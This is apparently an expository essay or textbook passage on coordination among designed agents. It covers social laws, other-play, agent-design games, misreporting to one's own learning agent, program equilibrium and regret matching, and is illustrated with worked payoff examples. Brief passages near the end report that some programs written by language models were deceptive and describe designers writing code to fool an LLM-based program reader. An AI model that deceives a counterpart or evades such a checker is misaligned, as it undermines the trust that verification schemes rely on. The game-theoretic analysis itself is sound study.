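They work this out for robots on a grid of $n$ rows and $n$ columns, where two robots must never occupy the same square. Under their first traffic law, every robot follows one fixed route that snakes through the whole grid. This prevents all collisions, even among robots that can't sense anything, but a robot may need around $n^2$ steps to reach a nearby square. Their second law lays a coarser network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, and prescribes how robots move within each block. It requires that robots can see the adjacent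 squares and that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of $n$. A trip that would take $t$ steps on an empty grid then takes about $t + 2n$. On a grid with 100 rows, a trip of 100 steps takes about 300, ignoring lower-order terms, whereas the snaking route could take nearly 10,000.

The stricter a law is, the more each agent knows about what the others will do, but the fewer actions it can use to reach its own goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent can get between any two designated states, whatever the other agents do within the law. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, but they identify conditions under which it takes polynomial time. A designer can tolerate a slow computation because it happens only once, before the agents start.

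Their guarantees concern goals that an agent either reaches or doesn't. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, extend the idea to rewards and chance outcomes. They compute what an agent would earn if it planned alone while the others followed some default behaviour, such as standing still. A system is $\alpha$-robust if every agent still gets at least a fraction $\alpha$ of that amount when they all carry out their solo plans at once. In their example, two agents start at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and must swap places. With no law, neither can rule out a collision, so neither can guarantee itself more than 0. If the law allows only clockwise moves, each reaches its corner and earns 1.

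The designer can use this to compare laws. If a strict law allows an agent a value of 6 and guarantees all of it, while a looser one allows 10 and guarantees 70 per cent, the looser law guarantees more, 7 rather than 6. The calculation assumes that the designer knows the model and that every agent obeys the law and follows an optimal solo plan.

A law can also be more stable than a convention because it leaves actions open. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) shows this with a game in which two agents choose among A, B, C and D. Each earns 1 if both keep to A and B. An agent that knows its partner will choose A can gain by switching to D, and one that knows its partner will choose B can gain by switching to C. So no convention that guarantees both agents 1 is stable. But D does badly against B, and C does badly against A. If the law only forbids C and D,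 an agent doesn't know which deviation would help, so keeping to the law is the safe choice.

Tennenholtz's result applies to agents that judge each option by its worst outcome. An agent that maximises its expected payoff might still deviate. If D earns 3 against A and 0 against B, and the agent considers A and B equally likely, D's expected payoff is 1.5. A designer who controls every agent can prevent this by forbidding C and D in the code. Research on social laws has mostly assumed this kind of control. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) says that unconditional obedience has been a basic assumption of the field since Shoham and Tennenholtz's work, and calls relaxing it an urgent problem.

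### Conventions that depend on arbitrary labels

The rule "L first" works only if both programs use the same names for the formats. Agents that learn their conventions may not share any names. Self-play, a common training method in which an agent practises with copies of itself, can produce conventions that no outsider would guess. The cooperative card game Hanabi is a standard test because players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the first card from the left. Two training runs can produce different conventions even when the same designer runs both.

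Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, propose a training method for agents that will meet without having practised together. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both get 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but separately trained agents settle on different ones. Choosing at random among the nine scores 0.11 on average. The agents should therefore choose the 0.9 lever, the only one they can both single out without labels.

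Other-play finds this answer by training an agent with a partner whose labels someone has shuffled. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and $J$ the team's expected payoff. Other-play chooses the pair of policies $\pi = (\pi^1, \pi^2)$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random. A code that works only when both agents have broken a tie in the same way scores badly on this measure. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other designer can't do better than to use it too, provided that neither has any labels to go by. The method also needs someone to supply the list of symmetries.

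Suppose the designer of the format game counts only the total payoff, which is 8 if the formats match and −4 if they clash. Swapping the names L and S then leaves the payoffs unchanged. An agent matches a randomly relabelled partner half the time whatever it does, so other-play gives an expected total of 2, no better than picking at random. Now add a fixed template as a third format, worth 2 to each agent if both use it and −2 to each otherwise. Under other-play, both agents use the template, for a total of 4. A shared ordering would still give 8, so a designer who can install one should do so, and use other-play only for agents whose labels the designer can't align.

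In Hanabi, researchers apply other-play by shuffling the colours an agent sees in each training game. Hu and colleagues found that the resulting agents scored higher with independently trained partners than self-play agents did. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents tend to hint at a card's rank to tell the partner to play it. This makes sense because the colours are interchangeable, while the ranks must be played in order. But using rank hints this way is still a convention, and a partner trained to use colour hints may not share it.

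Agents can fail to coordinate even when labels have meanings. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and its partner must guess which. The first agent can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that the partner can see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Without a shared code, the agents should remove the wall and take a sure 5. Many of the programs that language models wrote for this game instead used the order of the labels to choose a signal. Some paired the first animal, cat, with "on", while others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired cat with "off". Even a shared rule to sort alphabetically would fail if one agent had an English description and the other a German one, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

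When Hayler and colleagues gave the agents a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently removed the wall. The same instruction made agents too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played. One designer could write "on means cat" into both programs and collect 10 every time. (How well copies of one language model coordinate without such help is a separate question.)

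### Why two-player zero-sum games are easier

None of this trouble arises in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such games may have several equilibria, but the players don't need to agree on one. Let $u$ be player 1's expected payoff, so that player 2 gets $-u$, and suppose that $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(x, y) \;\ge\; u(x', y) \;\ge\; u(x', y').$$

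The left-hand inequality holds because $x$ is a best response to $y$. The right-hand one holds because $y'$ is player 2's best response to $x'$, so it keeps player 1's payoff as low as possible. The same argument with the two equilibria exchanged gives

$$u(x', y') \;\ge\; u(x, y') \;\ge\; u(x, y).$$

All these payoffs must therefore be equal, and their common amount is the value of the game. If player 1 takes $x$ from one equilibrium and player 2 takes $y'$ from the other, player 1 still gets the value and neither can gain by switching, so equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Each one also secures the value against any opponent, because player 2's best response to $x$ is $y$, and any other reply leaves player 1 with at least as much.

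A program for one side of such a game therefore needs no rule for selecting among equilibria, and it doesn't matter whether the opponent is rational. Hu and colleagues note that self-play, if it converges, finds an equilibrium, and that it has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. The private habits that cause Hanabi partnerships to fail do no harm here, because nobody has to understand them. An approximate equilibrium strategy guarantees slightly less than the game's value, and designers can sometimes measure the shortfall.

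Both properties fail when the agents' interests are mixed. In the format game, if player 1 plays its part of one pure equilibrium and player 2 plays its part of the other, each gets −2. The mixed equilibrium does not guarantee player 1 its expected payoff of 11/12 either. If player 2 always chooses S, player 1's equilibrium strategy of choosing L with probability 7/12 earns only 1/12. To guarantee 11/12, player 1 would have to choose L with probability 5/12, which is not its part of any equilibrium.

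The same failure can occur in a zero-sum game once there are more than two players. For example, the format game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player whose payoff offsets the two agents' combined payoff. This player has no choices to make, and it loses 8 when the formats match and gains 4 when they clash. The two agents still face exactly the same selection problem.

The favourable case mostly helps a designer who builds one player and knows nothing about the other. It is of little use to a designer who controls both players, since their total payoff is the same however they play.

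### Comparing programmed agents with rational ones

Programmed agents need much less knowledge than rational ones. They must know their roles and the rule, and be able to observe whatever the rule depends on, such as the coin or the round number. The designer must know that every agent is running the same version of the procedure, but can check this directly. To predict what rational agents will do, the designer would have to know their real payoffs and have reason to think that their expectations match.

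The two approaches also fail differently when the designer's model of the game is wrong. Suppose both agents are programmed to choose L, and the cost of processing language rises so much that player 2 now gets −3 instead of 3 when both use it. The agents still choose L and earn 5 and −3, so the designer has predicted their actions correctly but not their payoffs. If the agents were instead rational and knew the new costs, player 2 would choose S, which is now better for it whatever player 1 does. Player 1 would foresee this and also choose S, and they would earn 3 and 5. A designer who relied on their rationality but still had the old payoff table might have expected both to choose L, and would have been wrong about the actions too, although the outcome is much better than 5 and −3.

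Programming the solution concept into the agents makes their behaviour predictable, but someone has to notice when that behaviour stops being useful. The designer could have the agents recalculate whenever the payoffs change. Both agents would then need the new payoff table at the same time, because an agent that has it may choose S while its partner is still choosing L.

As with the TCP software, a single designer can also program a joint plan that rational agents would reject. Suppose player 2's agent can accept free-form language and send back a structured summary that player 1's owner finds valuable. If player 1 chooses L, the summary raises player 1's payoff by 3 to 8 and lowers player 2's by 1 to 2. If player 1 chooses S, both get −2, as with any other clash. Sending the summary is never a best response for player 2, because plain L earns it 3 when player 1 chooses L and S earns it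 5 when player 1 chooses S, so no equilibrium includes the summary. But when player 1 chooses L, the summary brings the total payoff to 10, compared with 8 in either pure equilibrium. A designer who can compare the two players' payoffs and wants the highest total should therefore program this plan into the agents.

The plan's instability becomes a problem only if player 2's agent gets a new owner who can change its code and cares solely about player 2's payoff. That owner would gain 1 by removing the summaries. Tennenholtz points out that when agents have different designers, it may be irrational for them to follow laws designed on the assumption that agents will obey.

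## When each designer chooses its own agent

Designers who agree on a procedure still build their own agents. Player 2's new owner could promise to keep sending the summaries but deploy a program that leaves them out. The agreement lasts only if it is stable, meaning that no designer gains by deploying a different agent while the others deploy the agreed one. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of agents instead of actions.

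### Agreements that survive dishonest agents

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, imagine representatives of several companies at a standards meeting. The representatives choose a protocol for their agents and hear which strategy works best under it, and then each company builds whatever agent it likes. Zlotkin and Rosenschein don't require the recommended strategies to be the only equilibrium, because the designers can agree on a good one at the meeting. Since that equilibrium is stable, no designer can gain by being the only one to deviate from it.

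Whether a protocol is stable depends on the task. In their postmen domain, two agents meet at a post office, declare which letters they have to deliver, and divide the letters to maximise the product of the distances they save. Suppose the post office stands on a ring road of eight equal stretches. Agent 1 has two letters, one for a house one stretch away in one direction and one for a house three stretches away in the other. Agent 2 has one letter, for a house on the far side, four stretches away. Alone, each agent would travel 8 stretches. A single trip round the ring delivers everything, so honest agents toss a coin to decide who makes it, and each travels 4 stretches on average.

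Agent 1 can do better by hiding the nearer letter. It then appears to need only 6 stretches, so it can refuse to go all the way round. Agent 2 can deliver agent 1's declared letter on its own trip without travelling any further, so the protocol assigns both letters to agent 2. Agent 1 secretly delivers the hidden letter and travels 2 stretches instead of an expected 4, while agent 2 travels 8. Any company that works this out will build an agent that hides letters.

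A different protocol removes the incentive to lie. A lottery chooses one agent to deliver all the declared letters, with the odds set to maximise the product of the agents' expected savings. If both are honest, each has an even chance. If agent 1 hides the nearer letter and has probability $p$ of making the trip, its apparent expected saving is $6 - 8p$ and agent 2's is $8p$. The product is largest at $p = 3/8$. Agent 1 then has a 3/8 chance of travelling 8 stretches, passing the hidden letter's address on the way. Otherwise it travels 2 stretches to deliver the hidden letter. On average it travels 4.25 stretches, a quarter of a stretch more than if it had been honest.

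This lottery doesn't stop every lie. An agent can also declare a decoy, an invented letter that it can write on the spot if the other agent asks for it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that decoys often benefit the liar in domains like the postmen's. They also prove that under the lottery no lie benefits an agent in concave domains, where adding a set of tasks to a list never creates more extra work than adding it to part of that list would. Sending faxes is concave if the only cost is connecting to each destination, but delivering letters generally isn't. Companies that adopt the lottery for deliveries because it worked for faxes could therefore encounter decoys.

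### The agent-design game

In Madmon and Tennenholtz's agent-design game, each player is a stakeholder that chooses which agent to deploy. The agents may differ in model, prompt, tools or training. A stakeholder's payoff is what it expects to earn when all the chosen agents interact, minus the cost of its own agent. Even if the interaction is long and complicated, the payoffs include only its expected results, so stakeholders can look for an equilibrium in an ordinary payoff table.

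Madmon and Tennenholtz's main example is automated contract bargaining. Player 1 chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. Player 2 has the same choice, and can also add a tool that looks up market prices. In each cell, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 1: expensive | Player 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: expensive** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
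| **Player 2: expensive + tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2: cheap + tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The cheap model is dominant for player 1, and the cheap model with the tool is dominant for player 2. Each player therefore gets a payoff of 3.90 in the only equilibrium. Both would do better if they used expensive models without the tool, with payoffs of 3.91 for player 1 and 4.23 for player 2. But if they agreed to do so, player 1 could gain 0.93 by switching to the cheap model, and player 2 could gain 0.81 by switching to the cheap model with the tool.

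In Madmon and Tennenholtz's model, the tool adds only 0.24 to the surplus the two sides divide, and player 2 pays 0.91 for it. Player 2 buys it because, when both models are cheap, it raises player 2's share of the surplus from 45 to about 53 per cent. If the platform bans the tool, both players still choose cheap models, and they earn 4.62 and 3.85. Their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. However, player 2 earns 0.05 less than before, so it has a reason to oppose the ban or look for a way round it.

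These payoffs are invented, but Madmon and Tennenholtz also build a table from data in GLEE, a benchmark that records how language models fare against one another in economic games. Two stakeholders, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them by alternating offers, with Alice's agent going first. Each payoff is an average over dozens of market settings. In the table's only equilibrium, Alice deploys Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob deploys Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their payoffs total about 0.073.

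Madmon and Tennenholtz then suppose that the platform offers only Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash. This raises the total payoff in equilibrium by about 11 per cent. If the platform also offers Gemini 1.5 Flash, there is a second equilibrium in which both stakeholders choose it and the total payoff is lower than with no restriction. A ban can create a bad equilibrium by removing models that a stakeholder would otherwise have switched to.

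The case study shows how a platform designer could calculate the effects of a rule before imposing it. It is weaker evidence about what stakeholders would do, since nobody observed them choosing. The 11 per cent gain is only about 0.008 in payoff, so small errors in the averages could change which models are in equilibrium. A stakeholder who knew which market its agent would enter would also want the payoffs for that market, and those payoffs could lead to a different equilibrium.

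### Deploying an agent that commits

A designer can sometimes do better by deploying an agent that doesn't always best-respond. In a game from Shoham and colleagues, Down is the row player's dominant strategy, but the row player does better against a learner by always playing Up. They conclude that one can't separate learning from teaching in a multi-agent setting, because the row player's actions also affect what the column player learns to do.

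The example becomes an agent-design game if the column player's designer can also choose its agent, say between a learner and an agent that always plays Left. The long-run payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Column: learner | Column: always Left |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: best-responder** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Row: always Up** | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |

The two companies are in equilibrium when one deploys an agent that always plays Up and the other deploys a learner, even though Up is a dominated action in every round. A designer who assumed that rational companies deploy agents that play dominant strategies would predict the wrong agent and the wrong payoffs for both companies.

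The commitment has to last. Suppose the column player uses fictitious play and has seen 100 rounds of Up. It will prefer Right as long as Up makes up more than a third of the rounds so far, so the row player's owner could switch to Down and earn 4 a round for almost 200 rounds before the learner reacted. An agent that played Up slightly more than a third of the time could keep the learner on Right indefinitely and average almost 3.67 a round. The column player would then average about 0.67, less than the 1 it gets from Down and Left. If the column player's designer foresees this, it may prefer to deploy the agent that always plays Left, which returns the row player to 2 and the column player to 1.

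In the format game, player 1's designer can deploy an agent that always chooses L. A learner playing against it will come to choose L, and player 1 will get 5 a round. Player 2's designer can likewise deploy an agent that always chooses S. If both designers do this, their agents will fail to coordinate in every round.

### Learning algorithms that are in equilibrium

One response is to require the learning algorithms themselves to be stable. In *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) require that no designer gain by replacing its own algorithm while the others keep theirs. They also require that the algorithms reach the desired payoff, and that a deviation become unprofitable, within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

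The format game shows how such a pair of algorithms can work. Suppose the agents don't know the payoffs at first, but after each round both see what each did and earned. They try each of the four combinations of formats once and then choose L every time. If player 2 departs from this plan, player 1 chooses L with probability 7/12 from then on, which limits player 2 to an average of 11/12 a round whatever it does. Player 2 can limit player 1 to 11/12 in the same way, by choosing L with probability 5/12. Player 2 would prefer to settle on S, but if it refuses to choose L, it gets 11/12 a round instead of 3.

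The same threat can protect the plan with the summaries. If player 2's owner removes them, it gains 1 in the first round. In every later round it gets at most 11/12 instead of 2, so it loses at least 13/12 a round and is worse off by the end of the second round. Punishment also hurts player 1, which gets only 1/12 a round if player 2 responds with S. A program will carry out the threat anyway, but player 1's owner may be tempted to call it off, and player 2's owner may count on that.

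Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that when agents can monitor one another perfectly, there is an efficient learning equilibrium whose target is the payoff of a Nash equilibrium. The 2004 journal version also covers algorithms that aim for the highest total payoff. With imperfect monitoring, an efficient learning equilibrium doesn't always exist, although it does when all agents have the same interests. In the example, an agent that couldn't see the other's payoffs wouldn't know which mixture to punish it with. Companies often keep their payoffs private, so a designer who wants to rely on the result has to check what each agent will observe.

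### Misreporting to one's own agent

Many users will take an existing learning algorithm and tell it what they want, rather than write their own. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users whose agents minimise regret in a repeated game. Each user chooses what to report to its own agent, so the users play a game among themselves, which Kolumbus and Nisan call a meta-game. They find that users generally have an incentive to misreport, and that the outcomes can differ greatly from those the standard analysis predicts.

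In the format game, user 1 could tell its agent that S always earns −2. The agent would learn to choose L, the other agent would adapt, and user 1 would get 5. Suppose that truthful reports lead the agents to each pure equilibrium half the time, for an average of 4 each. The users' own game is then:

| | User 2: truthful | User 2: misreports |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1: truthful** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **User 1: misreports** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

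It is not an equilibrium for both users to be truthful, since either would gain 1 by being the only one to lie. In both pure equilibria exactly one user lies, so the users face the same equilibrium-selection problem they hoped their agents would solve. The agents then pursue false payoffs, even though both may be working perfectly and the learning theory behind them may be correct.

Whether a user gains by misreporting depends on the rules. Suppose, for example, that two agents bid repeatedly at auction for items worth 10 to user 1 and 6 to user 2, and that each agent begins by trying all bids up to its declared value equally often. In a second-price auction the winner pays the other's bid, and a user who bids in person can do no better than bid the true value. But user 1 may gain by telling its learning agent that the item is worth 100. The agent's early bids will then exceed 6 about 94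 per cent of the time instead of 40 per cent. User 2's agent will lose almost every round, whatever it bids, and so will get little evidence that high bids are better than low ones. If it goes on bidding evenly between 0 and 6, user 1 pays about 3 per item. User 1 does not risk overpaying, because user 2's agent never bids more than 6.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, and user 1 gains nothing from the same lie. User 1's agent has a reason to lower its bid as far as it can while still winning, and user 2's agent has a reason to outbid it whenever the price falls below 6. If the bids settle, they settle near 6, whether user 1 has declared 10 or 100. User 2 can't gain by exaggerating either, since declaring 12 would make its agent win at a price of about 10 for items worth 6. So in this example, users have a reason to lie to their learning agents in the auction that rewards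 honest bids from people, but not in the one where people shade their bids.

### Programs that read each other

So far we have assumed that agents cannot inspect one another. In 2004 Tennenholtz considered what happens if they can. Each designer submits a program, which receives the text of all the submitted programs as input and then outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no designer can gain by submitting a different one.

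The standard illustration is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. *Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, uses a version in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is dominant, so ordinary agents that pursue these payoffs get 1 each. But if both designers submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one designer submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, so the designer who switched gets at most 1.

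This is consistent with the argument that defection is dominant, because that argument holds the other player's action fixed, whereas here changing one program also changes what the other program does. The programs let designers make cooperation conditional without a second round in which to retaliate.

Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, known as a folk theorem because it resembles an older one about repeated games. A program equilibrium can achieve any payoffs that some combination of strategies in the underlying game produces, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. In the format game that minimum is 11/12. The plan with the summaries gives payoffs of 8 and 2, so it qualifies even if the agents meet only once. Both designers submit the same program, which carries out its player's part of the plan if the two texts match and otherwise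 punishes the other player with the same mixtures as before. If player 2's designer deletes the summaries from its copy, the texts no longer match, and player 2 gets at most 11/12.

The theorem also makes it harder for a designer to predict behaviour from stability alone, because many more outcomes are now stable. The designers still have to agree on a plan before they write their programs. If each submits a matching program built around its own preferred format, the two texts differ and both programs punish.

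The programs also punish each other when their text differs only by a blank space. In the format game, the two punishing mixtures together form the mixed equilibrium, so one stray character reduces the payoffs from 5 and 3 to 11/12 each. A renamed variable or a security patch in one copy has the same effect. The test requires identical text and ignores behaviour, which is what the designers care about.

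### Testing what the other program does

One fix is to compare what the programs do. Van der Hoek and colleagues reject as unrealistic a program that cooperates if the other behaves the same way, because no practical programming language could include a general test for identical behaviour. They turn instead to model checking, which engineers use to verify whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a stated property. A program can then check a narrower property, such as whether the other program will cooperate with it.

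To keep that question manageable, van der Hoek and colleagues restrict strategies to decision trees whose branches depend on what the agents do. These conditions can be circular, so they look for stable outcomes, in which all the conditions on the branches taken are true. If both programs follow the rule "cooperate if the other cooperates", mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. If one program instead follows the rule "cooperate if the other defects", no outcome is stable. Deciding whether a collection of strategies has any stable outcome is NP-complete in general, so agents with long strategies may not be able to check in time.

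A second repair is a program known as FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem the statement is therefore provable, and with enough time both programs find the proof. This works even if the two FairBots have different text. FairBot does not cooperate with a program that always defects, since no sound system can prove that such a program cooperates.

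A third repair is simulation. A program can run the other program to see what it will do, but if each starts by running the other, neither ever stops. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that sometimes cooperates without running the other program, and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. If the probability of cooperating immediately is 0.05, two such programs go through about 20 levels of simulation on average before one ends the chain by cooperating. The result then passes back up the chain, so both cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

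Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into single-round programs in the same way. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof very brittle. They regard simulation as relatively robust because it responds identically to programs that behave identically. An extra blank space in the code no longer matters, and neither designer has to copy the other's code. However, simulation takes longer to run, and both designers must let the other side run their agents.

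### When the agent is a trained model

These methods suit short programs whose text determines their behaviour. A deployed agent is often a short script that sends a prompt to a language model, and its behaviour comes from the model's weights and the prompt. Two companies could therefore publish identical scripts and still deploy agents that behave differently. In the format game, player 1's model is proprietary, so its owner is unlikely to show anyone the weights. Even if it did, nobody can tell from reading billions of weights which format the agent will choose. Player 2 would also need evidence that the agent it inspected is the one now running.

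Simulation depends least on readable code, since player 2 only has to query a copy of player 1's agent. The copy must have the same prompt and tools, and it must not behave differently when simulated. If two companies use the same open-weight model, they could compare fingerprints of the weights, prompt and settings. This is the same as the identical-text test, and it also breaks when one company updates its model.

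Designers can also make conditional commitments without showing any code. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites legal contracts, in which each party's promise depends on the other's, and shops' promises to match competitors' prices. Price-matching promises can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller, so a stable agreement need not be good for anyone outside it.

Some recent work uses language models to write or read the programs, which leaves the decision in ordinary code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict and classify programs, and had them submit their own programs in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of these programs cooperated, some simply maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive, so making the code visible did not by itself produce honest agents.

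*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves what happens in every pairing of eight small programs, including ones that always cooperate or always defect. People wrote some of the proofs, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote others. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified them, so nobody has to trust the language model's reasoning. This is strong evidence about those eight programs, but it doesn't extend to an agent whose behaviour nobody can state in Lean.

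*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) departs further from the classical theory by using language models as approximate interpreters, which read another agent's code and respond to it without proving anything. An approximate reader can still support cooperation if it is accurate enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose the reader always recognises a cooperative program and detects a defecting one with probability $r$. A designer that submits a defecting program then expects $5(1-r) + r = 5 - 4r$, compared with 3 for cooperating, so defecting brings no gain if $r$ is at least one half. A reader that detects 80 per cent of ordinary defecting programs is well above this threshold. But a designer who wants to defect will write code to fool that particular reader, so the detection rate has to hold for such programs too.

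## Which equilibria learning agents reach

When a game repeats, agents that cannot read each other's code can still observe each other's play and adjust to it. A designer may hope that these adjustments lead to an equilibrium that nobody had to compute or announce. Whether they do depends on the learning rule and on whether the designer needs to predict the agents' average behavior or their next actions.

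### External regret and swap regret

Most guarantees for learning agents are about regret. Let $a_i^t$ be agent $i$'s action in round $t$ and $a_{-i}^t$ the actions of the others. After $T$ rounds, the agent's external regret is

$$R_i(T) = \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\big].$$

This is how much more per round the agent would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight. Swap regret allows more flexible alternatives. Let $\phi$ be a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, such as "throw scissors whenever you threw rock, and otherwise change nothing". Then

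$$S_i(T) = \max_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\big].$$

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because a swap rule may replace every action with the same one. Swap regret can also be much larger. Suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors for 1 point a win and −1 a loss, and they never tie but the other six combinations occur equally often. Each agent breaks even, as it would have with any fixed throw, so external regret is zero. But whenever an agent threw rock, its opponent threw paper or scissors equally often. Scissors would have beaten paper and tied with scissors, averaging half a point more per round than rock. Replacing paper with rock and scissors with paper gives the same gain, so swap regret is 0.5 per round.

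In the format game, external regret vanishes exactly when swap regret does. This is because each agent has only two actions, so always choosing L changes its play only in the rounds when it chose S, which is the same as replacing S with L.

### Regret matching, round by round

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) proposes a learning rule called regret matching. Suppose an agent has just chosen action L. It adds up how much its payoff would have changed if it had chosen another action, S, in every past round when it chose L, and divides the sum by the total number of rounds. If the result is positive, the agent switches to S with a probability proportional to that result. Otherwise it chooses L again.

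Suppose both agents in the format game use this rule, switching with probability equal to the regret divided by 14, and their formats clash in round 1.

| Round | Choices | Player 1's regret for its current action | Player 2's regret for its current action | Chance that each switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, S | 5 | 5 | 5/14 |
| 2 | L, L | (5 − 7)/2 = −1 | −5/2 | 0 |
| 3 | L, L | (5 − 14)/3 = −3 | −10/3 | 0 |

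After the clash, each agent would have earned 3 instead of −2 by choosing the other format, so each has a regret of 5. In the table, only player 2 switches. In round 2, player 1 would have earned 7 less by choosing S, which outweighs its earlier regret, and player 2 has no regret about L. Both therefore keep using L. Player 2's external regret after $T$ rounds is $5/T$, its regret from the initial clash averaged over all the rounds, which falls to 0.05 after 100 rounds.

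If player 1 alone had switched after round 1, the agents would have settled on S in the same way. The two cases are equally likely, so which agent gets its preferred format depends on chance.

An agent needs only its own payoff function and the history of play to use regret matching. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a variant for agents that know only their own available actions and the payoffs they have received. Owners can therefore keep their agents' payoffs private.

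### What vanishing regret guarantees

Let $\hat p_T(a)$ be the share of the first $T$ rounds in which the agents played the joint action $a$. Grouping the rounds by joint action gives

$$R_i(T) = \max_{a'} \sum_{a} \hat p_T(a)\,\big[u_i(a', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big].$$

If a mediator drew recommendations from $\hat p_T$, the sum would be agent $i$'s expected gain from committing to $a'$ before hearing its recommendation. If no agent's external regret exceeds a small amount, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within that amount. As the regrets vanish, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this a folk result. If swap regrets vanish, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, because the replacement rules include every way of disobeying particular recommendations. Hart and Mas-Colell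 prove that average play under regret matching approaches this set with probability one. The agents don't need an actual mediator, because their shared history correlates their actions.

The guarantee doesn't determine where in the set play will end up. If both agents in the format game choose L in every round, neither has any regret. The same is true if they alternate between both choosing L and both choosing S. Each then earns 4 on average, while player 1 would have earned 1.5 by always choosing L and 0.5 by always choosing S, and player 2 the reverse. Agents that randomise independently at the mixed equilibrium also have no regret in the long run, although they earn only 11/12 each on average.

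In the format game, the long-run frequencies must satisfy the same four inequalities as under Aumann's common-prior assumption. A designer who knows only that both agents' regret vanishes can therefore conclude that they will clash in at most 37 rounds out of 72. Each agent will also average at least 11/12, a guarantee that holds for a no-regret agent whatever its partner does. To get a particular outcome, the designer has to add something, such as a convention or payments that steer the learners.

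### Average play and current play

Average play can be a poor predictor of the next round. If the agents alternate between the two formats, they never clash, but each chooses L half the time, so someone who looked only at their separate averages might expect a clash in half the rounds. If a designer trains two agents and deploys their final strategies, a guarantee about average play during training also doesn't cover those strategies.

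The best-known negative results about Nash equilibrium concern current play, the mixed strategies agents are using at a given moment. A learning process is uncoupled if no agent's rule depends on the other agents' payoff functions. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no uncoupled process is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium, even when the equilibrium is unique.

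*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) specifies the class of rules this theorem covers. Time is continuous, and each agent's strategy changes smoothly in response to everyone's current mixed strategies and its own payoffs. Convergence means that play approaches the equilibrium from every starting point and returns to it at an exponential rate after a small disturbance.

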